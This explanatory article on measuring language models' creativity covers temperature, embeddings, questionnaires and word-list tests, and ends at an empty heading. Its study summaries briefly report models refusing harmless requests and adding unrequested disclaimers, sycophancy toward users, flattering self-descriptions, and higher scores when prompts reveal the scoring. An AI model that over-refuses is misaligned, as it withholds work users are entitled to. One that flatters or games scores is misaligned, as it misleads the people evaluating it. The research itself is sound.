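# Measuring the creativity of large language models from the stories they write

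## What it means to measure the creativity of a language model

Psychologists have measured creativity in people for more than half a century, using questionnaires, short tests and samples of creative work. Since about 2022, researchers have applied the same methods to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of them try to work out how creative a model is from the stories it writes. To do this, they need a definition of creativity, a view of what a piece of writing can reveal about its writer, and a way to turn a story into numbers.

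### How a language model produces a story

A language model is a system trained on very large amounts of text to continue or respond to text. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, based on the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A 500-word story takes several hundred draws, and drawing "lighthouse" instead of "kitchen" early on changes the probabilities for every later token. This is why the same prompt (the instruction a user types in) yields a different story each time.

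A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely words. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that after the words "The letter lay on the" a model gives "table" a probability of 0.6, "floor" 0.3 and "moon" 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. At 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Near zero the software picks "table" almost every time.

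A researcher can make a model's word choices more unusual by raising the sampling temperature, without changing anything the model has learned. Any single story is also just one of a great many the model could have written. A claim about the model, rather than about one story, should therefore be based on many stories generated at a stated temperature.

### Novel and appropriate

In cognitive science, creativity usually means producing something both novel and effective, where "effective" means that it suits the task or that people value it (Benedek, 2026, *Creativity*). Psychologists agree on this so widely that they call it the standard definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). The definition requires effectiveness because novelty alone is easy to produce, since even a random string of letters is new. Kant remarked that "there can be original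 nonsense", and a language model will produce it at a high enough temperature.

Both conditions are hard to define precisely. The philosopher Margaret Boden separates what is new to its creator from what is new in all of history, and only the first is necessary for creativity. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz got there first, because Newton did not copy it. It is hard to say what "new to its creator" means for a language model, which has learned from more text than any person could read. Copying is a clearer test, because a passage that a model reproduces from its training text is not creative in either of Boden's senses.

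Some philosophers deny that creativity requires appropriateness. They often cite ingenious murders and instruments of torture, which seem creative but have no value. Berys Gaut replies that a creative thing need only be good of its kind. Not everyone accepts this, but it is a workable standard for fiction. A horror story can meet it by working as a horror story, even if it is neither pleasant nor improving.

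"Creative" can also describe a product, a process or a person, and evidence about one of these may be poor evidence about the others. For a language model, the product is the story, and the process is the computation and random sampling that produced it. The closest equivalent to the person is any stable tendency that makes one model's stories more creative than another's. Psychologists call such a tendency a trait if it recurs across occasions and tasks and distinguishes one individual from another.

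Some philosophers add that only something made by an agent can be creative, so a snowflake does not qualify, however intricate and new it is. Benedek observes that AI, as of 2026, lacks the drive to seek meaning or personal expression that moves human creators. Researchers can still score a story as a product, but both points limit what they can conclude from a high score about the system that wrote it. Even researchers who set agency aside still have to justify inferring a trait of the model from the stories it wrote.

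### Machine psychology

This kind of research takes its name from Thilo Hagendorff's *Machine Psychology* (2023), which proposed treating language models as participants in psychology experiments, using tests designed for humans. The approach is behaviourist in that researchers vary the prompts and record the outputs without examining the inside of the network. Hagendorff argued that a large neural network is about as opaque as a brain, which psychologists have studied through language for decades. Machine psychology aims to describe how a model behaves, whereas ordinary AI benchmarks exist mainly to help developers raise its score.

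Hagendorff's examples included an early test of creativity, a 2022 study in which Stevenson and colleagues gave GPT-3 the Alternative Uses Task. Participants in this task think of unusual uses for an everyday object. Hagendorff also said that researchers should reword human tests, because the originals may be in a model's training text. He recommended trying many variants of each prompt, because small changes in wording can change the answers considerably. He doubted that automatic scoring would be reliable enough for long outputs, such as the stories that some researchers score by computer, and recommended human assistants.

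Calling a model "creative" applies a psychological term to a machine. Hagendorff conceded that the mechanisms in humans and machines differ, but defended such terms because they help to explain patterns in behaviour that a description of the network does not. People also call each other creative without knowing which neurons are involved. Measuring stories requires only a weaker sense of the word, which describes a pattern in what the model writes and leaves open what produces it.

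Machine psychology is easy to confuse with the use of models as cheap stand-ins for human participants, which Hagendorff called "reverse machine psychology" and which has drawn heavy criticism. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded questions in ways that greatly changed their meaning, and found that models' answers then differed from people's. This happened even with CENTAUR, a model further trained on data from psychology experiments. The result is evidence against using models to learn about people. Researchers can still study models for their own sake, but the result suggests that a test that works on people may measure something else in a machine.

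### Four kinds of evidence

In *Personality Data*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, the psychologist David Funder sorts the clues to a person's character into four kinds. These kinds apply fairly well to language models too, so they can help us classify a story as evidence. The table shows how they apply, using illustrative examples.

| Kind of evidence | For a person | For a language model |
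|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Rates "I have many wild ideas" from 1 to 5 | Answers the same questionnaire |
| Reports by others | Two friends describe her character | Another model, or a regular user, describes its character |
| Behaviour | Lists uses for a brick; writes a story | Does the same tasks |
| Life outcomes | Has published three novels | Has a record in the world, such as stories that magazines accepted |

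Questionnaires are a form of self-report. Creativity tests and stories both belong under behaviour, because the participant does something and the researcher measures the result. They differ in degree, since a test is short and has a fixed scoring rule, while a story is long and can't be marked right or wrong. Readers' ratings of a story's creativity also measure behaviour, because the readers are judging a text and, unlike the friends in the second row, may know nothing about its writer.

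Funder holds that every kind of clue is ambiguous and that a sensible investigator collects all of them. Self-reports are cheap, and in people they draw on a lifetime of private knowledge, but they can be biased or wrong. Behavioural evidence is more direct, but it is expensive to gather and its meaning is often uncertain.

The first drawback mostly disappears with models. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same four-part scheme to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It drew on 345,667 complete records of agents at work, far more than researchers could collect in a study of people, and found that the models' self-reports matched this behaviour only weakly. The second drawback remains. If a model writes a gloomy story, it may have a general tendency to write gloomy stories, or the prompt may have mentioned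 a funeral.

### Mednick's associative theory

Much of the interest in measuring stories by computer rests on the theory of creative thinking in *The associative basis of the creative process* (Mednick, 1962). Mednick defined creative thinking as forming associated elements into new combinations that meet some requirement or are useful, and held that the more remote the elements are from one another, the more creative the result. He named three ways in which remote elements can come together: serendipity, when chance brings them to mind at the same time; similarity, as when one word rhymes with another; and mediation, when a third idea connects them. He built the Remote Associates Test on this theory. Participants have to find the idea that connects the words they are given, such as "cheese" for "rat", "blue" and "cottage".

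Mednick also thought that creative and uncreative people associate words differently. An uncreative person who hears "table" thinks of "chair" so strongly that few other words come to mind. Mednick called this a steep associative hierarchy. In his theory, a creative person has a flat hierarchy, in which "chair" is only slightly stronger than "leg" or "food", so more remote ideas can also come to mind.

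Nobody tested this part directly for half a century. Benedek and Neubauer (2013), in *Revisiting Mednick's Model on Creativity-Related Differences in Associative Hierarchies*, asked 150 students to write down everything that came to mind in 60 seconds for each of six words, and compared the most creative third with the least creative third. The two groups had practically the same hierarchies, and were equally likely to answer "street" with "car", for example. But the most creative students produced about 16 associations a minute, compared with 13 for the least creative, and their associations were less common on average, largely because people who go faster run out of obvious answers sooner. Johnson, Kaufman and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent semantic integration (DSI)*, however, cite later studies of memory as a network in which people who do well on creativity tests have more densely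 connected networks of concepts, which fits some of Mednick's predictions.

Measuring remoteness in a language model's story relies only on Mednick's claim about products, that combinations of distant ideas tend to be more creative. The dispute over memory matters less here because the measure does not assume flat associative hierarchies, and a high score would not show that a model has one.

### Embeddings and semantic distance

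Applying the theory to a text requires a measure of how remote one word is from another. Benedek and Neubauer based theirs on how many people gave the same response. About 73% of their students wrote "car" in response to "street", so "car" got an uncommonness of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. This method works for six chosen words, but is hardly practical for every pair of words in a story.

The usual alternative is to compute remoteness from a large body of text. The principle goes back to the linguist J. R. Firth: "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". "Teacher" and "educator" both turn up near "student", "classroom" and "school", so a program that tracks which words occur together will treat the two as similar. It stores each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. Two are enough to show the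 arithmetic:

- teacher = (4, 3)
- educator = (3, 4)
- volcano = (−3, 4)

Each pair of numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the origin on graph paper. The cosine similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It equals the sum of the products of the matching numbers, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. For "teacher" and "educator", the sum is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. Each arrow has length √(16 + 9) = 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For "teacher" and "volcano", the sum is 4 × (−3) + 3 × 4 = 0, so the similarity is 0.

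Semantic distance is one minus the cosine similarity. "Teacher" is therefore 0.04 from "educator" and 1 from "volcano". The distance depends only on direction, so an arrow to (8, 6), which points the same way as the arrow for "teacher" but is twice as long, would be at distance 0 from it.

Older methods gave each word a single embedding, so "bank" had the same numbers whether it meant the side of a river or a place that holds money. Newer methods, such as Google's BERT, compute a new embedding each time a word occurs, using the sentence around it. BERT is itself a language model, so a researcher who scores another model's stories with it is using one language model to measure another, and the distances between embeddings depend on which model computes the embeddings.

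Johnson and colleagues average such distances over the words of a story, a measure they call divergent semantic integration. Word networks are a different way to study a story's structure, linking its meaningful words into a graph. Distance alone covers at most the novelty half of the definition of creativity, since words picked at random from a dictionary would also be far apart but would not form a story.

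### Correlation, reliability and validity

The basic statistical tool for judging whether any such number is a good measure is the correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1, two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line; at 0, they have no straight-line relation; at −1, one falls in a perfectly straight line as the other rises. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. Among Benedek and Neubauer's students, a person's rating of their own creativity correlated at 0.17 with their score on a test of unusual uses for objects, which is about 3% of the variation. It correlated much more strongly, at 0.61 or about 37% of the variation, with another self-report, a questionnaire about how often they have ideas.

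W. W. Norton's *Wrapping It Up* defines reliability as the stability or repeatability of a measurement. One common check is to split the material in half. A researcher with 40 stories from each of several models can randomly divide each model's stories into two sets of 20, average the scores in each set, and calculate the correlation, r, between the two sets of averages across the models. Because r is based on half-sized sets, a standard correction, 2r/(1 + r), is used to estimate the reliability of the full set. For example, a correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.75. If the estimate is low, the ranking of the models depends on which stories were sampled.

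Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. A measure can be perfectly reliable without being valid. For example, counting the words in a story gives the same answer every time but is a poor guide to creativity. Researchers usually check validity for stories by comparing the computed scores with ratings by human readers, who also disagree with one another.

A measure that is valid for people may also be invalid for a language model. A person who answers "cheese" when asked for a word that links "rat", "blue" and "cottage" has probably searched through associations to find it, but a language model may have been trained on text that contains the puzzle and its answer.

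## Questionnaires and what models say about themselves

A questionnaire is the quickest way to look for a trait in a language model. A model can rate ten statements in seconds, while a set of stories takes longer to generate and much longer to read. But the evidence so far suggests that a model's answers can't replace the stories, because they don't predict how creatively it writes. That evidence is weaker for creativity than for some other traits.

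### From a statement to a score

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked models to rate statements such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for" by replying with a single number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Contreras put every statement in a new conversation so that earlier answers could not affect the rating, and had each model rate each statement 30 times at a temperature of 1.

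Repetition is needed because the model samples its answer at random, like any other token. Suppose a model gives "3" a probability of 0.1, "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.3. A single run could produce any of them, but the average over many runs approaches 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.2. Some developers disclose the probabilities, which lets researchers calculate this average directly. Contreras did so for seven models, and the results correlated at 0.999 with the averages of 30 runs.

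For some statements, agreement means a lower score on the trait. A model that agrees with "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question", for example, is describing itself as less long-winded. Contreras therefore subtracted the ratings for these statements from 6, which turns a 5 into a 1. A model's score on a trait is the average of its ratings for all the statements about that trait, after this reversal.

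These scores are very repeatable. Contreras compared each model's scores from the first 15 runs with those from the last 15, and the correlation was at least 0.965 for every trait. But repeatable scores aren't necessarily valid. Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024), in *Is Machine Psychology here?*, reviewed 25 studies that gave psychological tests to models and found that only seven had tried to test validity. They also point out that a researcher can get perfect repeatability by turning off the randomness, but this shows only that the software picks the same answer every time.

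### The scales nearest to creativity

Two kinds of self-report measure something close to creativity. The first measures openness to experience, which covers curiosity, imagination and an interest in art. Openness is one of the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. The others are conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A typical openness item is "I would enjoy creating a work of art".

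The other is creative self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their own creative ability. *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026), a study of people designing buildings, measured it with items such as "I am good at coming up with new ideas" and "My responses to the task were creative". Researchers have also given models a scale of general self-efficacy, which is confidence in dealing with difficulties of any kind.

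Even in people, self-ratings are a poor guide to creative performance. The two correlated only weakly among Benedek and Neubauer's students. A model is arguably in a worse position, because those students could at least remember things they had made. A new conversation normally contains none of the model's earlier stories, so its answer has to come from its training and the wording of the question.

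### Wording and context

Contreras cites work by Akshat Gupta and colleagues in which rephrasing the prompt, reordering the answer options or reversing the scale could give the same model nearly opposite results on a personality questionnaire.

Contreras also found that question format had a large effect on scores. Besides 240 plain statements, the questionnaire had 60 short scenarios about the same tendencies, each with four possible responses. If both formats measured the same thing, a model that scored high on one should have scored high on the other, but the average correlation between them was −0.07. Contreras shuffled the four responses each time, so a preference for a particular position, such as the first, can't explain the mismatch.

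Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect a model's answers. Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, gave ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, which has ten items and is scored from 10 to 40. Shuffling the items made almost no difference. But one model, Qwen3-30B, scored 10 when given only the questionnaire and 30 when it had first answered three maths questions. A smaller model from the same family dropped from 29 to 19. A person's confidence might also shift after a maths test, but a measure of *general* confidence should not change by 20 points.

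A published questionnaire, like other human tests, may be in a model's training text. Nine of the 25 studies that Löhn and colleagues reviewed did not mention this possibility.

### Socially desirable answers

For many items, one answer simply sounds better. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, gave two personality questionnaires to 365 people and about 400 times each to three of OpenAI's GPT models. All three models rated themselves as more extraverted, agreeable and open than the people did. On the items about cruelty, GPT-4 Turbo answered "not at all like me" every single time. (GPT-3.5 was an odd exception, and rated itself as crueller than the people did.)

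Contreras cites a study by Salecha and colleagues in which models' answers moved up to 1.2 standard deviations further towards the desirable end as the models saw more of a questionnaire. The shift was larger in more capable models. Putting each item in a new conversation should limit the shift, but it can't remove a preference that is present in every conversation.

Much of that preference probably comes from training. Developers first train a model to continue text and then train it further to be a helpful assistant. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave a Big Five questionnaire to six models before and after this further training. Afterward, the models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness and about one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. This makes openness a less reliable sign of creativity, since a chatbot may score high because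 its developers trained it to sound agreeable and curious. The same training changes how a model writes stories, but the two changes may not go together.

The self-efficacy results are consistent with this. Across the ten models that Jackson and colleagues tested, the highest-rated item was about usually finding several solutions to a problem, with a combined score of 34 to 37 out of 40. The lowest-rated, at 11 to 12, was about finding ways to get what one wants when someone objects. An AI company would welcome a high rating from its model on the first item but be alarmed by one on the second.

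A related bias is the tendency to agree with any statement, so a model may agree both that it is talkative and that it is quiet. In Contreras's study, this bias was so strong on extraversion that the reversed items had to be removed. Reversing half the items helps cancel the bias in the average, but the average is then a poor measure of the trait.

### Items that do not group as they do in people

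Averaging ten openness items makes sense only if they measure something in common. Psychologists check this with factor analysis, which finds groups of items, called factors, whose ratings rise and fall together. People who would enjoy making art also tend to like the idea of a classical concert, which is part of the reason psychologists treat openness as one trait.

Peereboom and colleagues ran this check on the HEXACO-60, a questionnaire that measures six traits with ten items each. People's answers mostly fell into the intended groups. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reversed items, so the answers grouped by how the statements were worded rather than what they were about. GPT-4 Turbo's answers varied too little to analyse.

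The correlations between traits also differed from those in people. People who rate themselves as honest and humble tend to score low on traits such as cruelty and entitlement, with correlations between −0.33 and −0.57. In GPT-3.5, the same correlations were about +0.4. A researcher could still calculate an average openness score for such a model, but the score might not correspond to any single tendency.

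Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection to this evidence. They treated 400 runs of one model as 400 different people. If a model is more like one individual, the runs differ mainly through random sampling, and there is no reason to expect the pattern found across people. One person who filled in the questionnaire 400 times might not produce it either.

Contreras avoided this problem by comparing 25 different models. Their answers formed five stable groups, but these did not match the Big Five. So models differ in an orderly way in how they describe themselves, but they may not differ in the same way when they do something else.

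### Comparing answers with behaviour

Han and colleagues tested this with 12 models trained as assistants. Each model filled in the Big Five questionnaire and another on self-control, then did several psychology tasks. In a card game, it chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. In a test of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. Other tasks measured stereotyping and how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

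Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better, but only one, Qwen3-235B, was clearly above chance, at 82%.

Han and colleagues also told the models to play an agreeable character. The models rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their tendency to give in to the user changed little and inconsistently.

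A card game is arguably a long way from a statement about one's personality. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) narrowed this distance by building the behavioural test from the questionnaire itself. They reworded statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as claims about the advice a model gives, then turned each claim into realistic requests for advice. Each of the 2,262 requests has one course of action that fits the claim and one that goes against it. In one request, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people who considered this case said to wait, while the model Grok 4 recommended booking.

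To compare models' self-ratings with their advice, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only scenarios that divided people, so that common sense would not settle the answer. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most of them recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. However, a rating from 1 to 7 and a percentage of scenarios are not on the same scale, and different scenarios could have given a different percentage. Comparing the models with each other gives stronger evidence of a mismatch, because those that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it in their advice.

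The questionnaires may also perform poorly because human traits don't describe models well. Contreras designed a study to test this, using 300 items about things models are known to do, such as flattering users, refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. To observe the models' behavior, Contreras gave them 20 everyday prompts and collected 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses, and three model judges (language models asked to rate texts in place of human readers) rated all of them. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

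| Factor | What a high score means | Self-report and human raters | Self-report and model judges | Human raters and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays in scope, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
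| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between the models' self-reports and human ratings was 0.09. Unreliable ratings don't fully explain this low correlation, since the human and model judges agreed fairly well with each other. They agreed most on guardedness, so some models are more cautious than others, but the cautious ones did not describe themselves that way. Self-reports matched human ratings best on verbosity, with a correlation of 0.40, although self-rated verbosity correlated only weakly with the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

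Boldness, the factor closest to creativity, had a correlation of only 0.10 with human ratings. But with 25 models this estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.33 to 0.47, so a moderate correlation remains possible. The prompts were also nothing like requests for stories, and one asked for restaurant recommendations.

On responsiveness, self-report agreed much better with the model judges than with the people. If this is real, a researcher who checked a questionnaire only against model judges would conclude that it worked. Contreras found that neither the length nor the formatting of the responses explained the difference. But this is a single result with a p-value of 0.04, and Contreras did not correct for looking at several factors, so it is a reason for caution more than an established fact.

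The large study of AI agents mentioned earlier points the same way.

### Asking about a specific behaviour

The best reply to all this is *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), by Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, who include everyone who wrote *The Personality Illusion*. They argue that the earlier tests were unfair in two ways. The tests used broad traits to predict specific behaviour, which works poorly even in people, where the correlation rarely exceeds about 0.20. The tests also put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, so the model did not have its questionnaire answers in context during the task.

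They therefore turned to the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's attitudes, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control shape their intentions, and that their intentions shape their behaviour. Its questionnaires name the exact behaviour and situation, so a model might rate whether it intends to flip cards carefully in this card game, rather than whether it is cautious, as it might on a Big Five questionnaire. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

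Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models both kinds of questionnaire, along with tasks on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. They measured honesty by how well a model's stated confidence held up when it reviewed its answers. They tested each model in 54 settings, varying the temperature, random seed, general instructions and version of the questionnaire. The correlations show whether a model that reported more of something in a given setting also did more of it there.

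When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behavior about as well as they do in people. The correlation was 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game, with an average of 0.40. On the same three tasks, even the best Big Five traits had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.07. For implicit bias, the correlation was negative (−0.59). The more strongly a model's answers expressed an intention to avoid stereotypes, the more stereotypes it tended to produce. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected something like this, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it.

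But a match within one conversation has two possible explanations. Training may have shaped both the model's answers and its behavior. Or the questionnaire may act as a mild instruction, so that a model that has just endorsed a careful strategy plays carefully because its answer is still in the context. To separate these explanations, Kocielnik and colleagues moved the task to a new conversation.

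| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The link disappeared for sycophancy but largely held for honesty and implicit bias. The last column suggests why. Models showed almost the same implicit bias with and without the questionnaire, so it was presumably set by training. Their sycophancy in one condition did not predict their sycophancy in the other, even though their self-ratings stayed fairly consistent (0.59). Their behaviour changed when the questionnaire was removed, as one would expect if the questionnaire had been acting as an instruction.

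Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall, which is fewer than the averages suggest. Kocielnik and colleagues also call the honesty result provisional. Giving the models characters to play made their self-ratings more consistent between conversations, but it did not restore the lost correlations, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

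Kocielnik and colleagues show that other questions can succeed where Big Five questionnaires fail. But their correlations compare one model with itself in different settings. Self-ratings can show whether one model is more creative than another only if they track differences *between* models, as in Contreras's study. Kocielnik and colleagues' main results don't address that.

A researcher could ask a model a specific question about creativity, such as whether it intends to avoid a predictable ending in its next story. If the model then wrote the story in the same conversation, its answer might well predict the kind of ending it wrote, but partly because the question had suggested the idea and so changed the story. If the model wrote the story in a separate conversation, how well the answer predicted it would depend largely on whether the story's originality comes mostly from training, like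 implicit bias, or mostly from the prompt, like sycophancy.

### Self-rated creativity and creative work

No published study seems to have correlated models' ratings of their own creativity with the creativity of their stories. The closest is *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models* (2024), in which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues gave six models 700 questions covering seven kinds of creative task, including writing a story from a title such as "The Invisible Elephant". GPT-4 scored the answers for the number and variety of ideas, originality and detail. The models also filled in several questionnaires.

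Self-reported general self-efficacy had a rank correlation of 0.56 with creativity, but openness, the trait that should matter most, had a correlation of just 0.05. The 0.56 is weak evidence that more confident models are more creative. Its p-value was below 0.0001, which six models alone could not produce, so the calculation must have used many more data points than there were models. The creativity scores also combined stories with six other tasks, and they came from a model judge, the kind of rater that agreed suspiciously well with self-reports on one of Contreras's factors.

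Jackson and colleagues found no clear relation between general self-efficacy and performance, but their test was not strong. All ten models answered every maths and common-sense question correctly, so their performance could differ only on three summarising tasks. Grok 4, which rated itself highest overall, missed details in some of its summaries.

Models can also rate a story after writing it, which is more like reviewing a text than filling in a questionnaire. In *Steering Large Language Models to Evaluate and Amplify Creativity* (2024), a small model, Llama 3 8B, gave most of its stories about 7 on a scale from 0 to 9, whether they came from creative or uncreative prompts. A score computed from the model's internal activity separated the two kinds of story well, so the model had information about creativity that its ratings did not reflect. A larger version, Llama 3 70B, did about as well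 as a human annotator at comparing stories, so this failure may be limited to small models.

The claim that a model's self-rated creativity predicts little about its stories is thus an inference. It seems reasonable, because self-report did badly on most of the traits that researchers have checked, including the one closest to originality, and assistant training raises openness scores in particular. But a fairly modest study could overturn it. Researchers would ask models specific questions about their fiction, collect their stories in separate conversations and have people rate the stories. By Contreras's estimate, reliably detecting a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models, twice as many as in any of the studies above.

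## Short creativity tests based on word lists and object uses

A creativity test scores something a model produces, such as ten unrelated words or twenty uses for a brick. Most objections to self-report don't apply, because a model can't raise its score by describing itself flatteringly and doesn't need insight into its own tendencies. But a test that identifies creative people might instead identify models that have memorised good answers or are more capable in general, so researchers have to check whether the scores predict how well models do more substantial creative work.

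### The Alternative Uses Task

In the Alternative Uses Task, psychologists score each list of unusual uses on fluency (the number of answers), flexibility (the number of different kinds of answer), originality and sometimes elaboration (the amount of detail). The prompt usually fixes the number of answers a model gives, so fluency means little for models, and studies of them concentrate on originality.

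Human judges traditionally rated originality. Researchers now often use software trained on human ratings. The scores from one such program, OCSAI, had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings, according to *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026). But originality is only half of the definition of creativity. *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models* (Nath, Dayan and Stevenson, 2024) gives the example of using a brick as a ribbon, which is original but inappropriate. The early study of GPT-3, *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test* (2022), also used expert ratings of usefulness and surprise.

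Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, gave the task to 14 models. Their prompt, printed in the preprint, allowed ideas that were "silly or strange". Every model scored above the average person, with mean scores between the 66th and 78th percentiles of a sample of 151 people. But only 3 of 1,061 responses reached the human top 10%, compared with the roughly 106 expected if the models had matched people at the top end.

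Even the models' above-average scores may be inflated, because their training data may include many lists of uses for a brick. For this reason, a review, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (2026), advises treating GPT-4's advantage over people on such classic tests as an upper bound.

### The Divergent Association Task

Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, tried a test that needs no judges. In the Divergent Association Task, or DAT, participants name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a program computes the average semantic distance between them. For n words, the score is

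DAT = 100/(n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ))

Here cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two different words. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, and dividing by n(n − 1) accounts for this.

If someone names only "cat", "dog" and "thimble", the similarities might be 0.80 for cat and dog, 0.10 for cat and thimble, and 0.15 for dog and thimble. Subtracting each from 1 gives distances of 0.20, 0.90 and 0.85. The score is 100 times their average, which is 65. If "justice" replaces "dog", and its similarity is 0.05 to "cat" and 0 to "thimble", the distances become 0.95, 0.90 and 1.00, and the score rises to 95. Scorers usually keep the first seven valid words, so one misspelling doesn't invalidate a list.

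The evidence that this works in people is modest. As Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, DAT scores correlate with scores on the Alternative Uses Task at about 0.32 to 0.51, but Alternative Uses scores correlate with people's reports of their own creative achievements at only about 0.17 to 0.22. Olson said in McGill University's *Measuring creativity, one word at a time* that the DAT "measures only a sliver of one type of creativity".

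### High scores without creativity

*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) drew 500 lists of random nouns and scored them in the same way as lists from 15 models. No model scored higher on average than the random lists at any temperature tested.

Models also tend to do better when the prompt reveals what earns a high score. When Nakajima and colleagues told models to choose words that would maximise their DAT score, most scored higher than with the normal instructions. Just naming the test can help, presumably because some models were trained on text about the DAT. In the study by Haase and colleagues, doing so moved the average model from the 53rd to the 60th percentile of human scores, although one small model did worse.

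Schapiro and colleagues went further and wrote a short program to take the test. It starts with a random noun from a list of about 42,000 and then keeps adding the noun that is furthest, on average, from those it has already chosen. This is a greedy algorithm, meaning that it takes the best option at each step without planning ahead. It averaged 94.1, compared with 78.4 for people and 81.1 for 55 language models. (The human figure comes from one set of embeddings and the other two from an average over three, so the gaps are approximate.)

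Nakajima and colleagues' conclusion that the DAT is not a valid test of creativity in models seems premature, because its validity depends on how the models get their scores. Teachers can learn something about children from a spelling test, even though a dictionary would get full marks. A model's DAT score should help predict how creative its stories are if the model is good at connecting remote ideas in general, but should be of little use if the model has memorised a list of distant words or learned something like the greedy algorithm.

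### Adding a cue word

Nakajima and colleagues propose their own remedy, the conditional DAT, which adds to the usual instructions a requirement that all ten words relate to a cue word. Given the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words such as "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and "inclusion". The novelty score is the ordinary DAT score for the list. The appropriateness score is the average of 100 × (1 + cosine similarity) between the cue and each word, so words closer to the cue score higher.

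A model must pass an appropriateness check before its novelty counts. Across 539 cues, its words must be closer to the cue on average than random nouns are, by a statistically significant margin, which disqualifies random lists. Models that pass are ranked by novelty. Smaller models generally ranked higher, while larger ones stayed closer to the cue and had lower novelty. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that further training as an assistant makes models more conservative, but did not test this directly.

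The ranking is hard to interpret because all 15 models passed the check at every temperature. To pass, a model only has to beat random nouns, which is easy, and it gains nothing by being more appropriate than that. The finding that smaller models are more creative could therefore mean only that they stray further from the cue. Nakajima and colleagues also plotted the two scores against each other, which is more informative, and no model was best on both. Their human comparison has 99 lists from 11 people, which is too few to show which balance of the two scores is better.

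The choice of embeddings also affects how the models rank. Three of the four sets tested ranked the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. The ranking from the fourth, BERT, did not correlate significantly with any of the others.

### Comparing test scores with creative work

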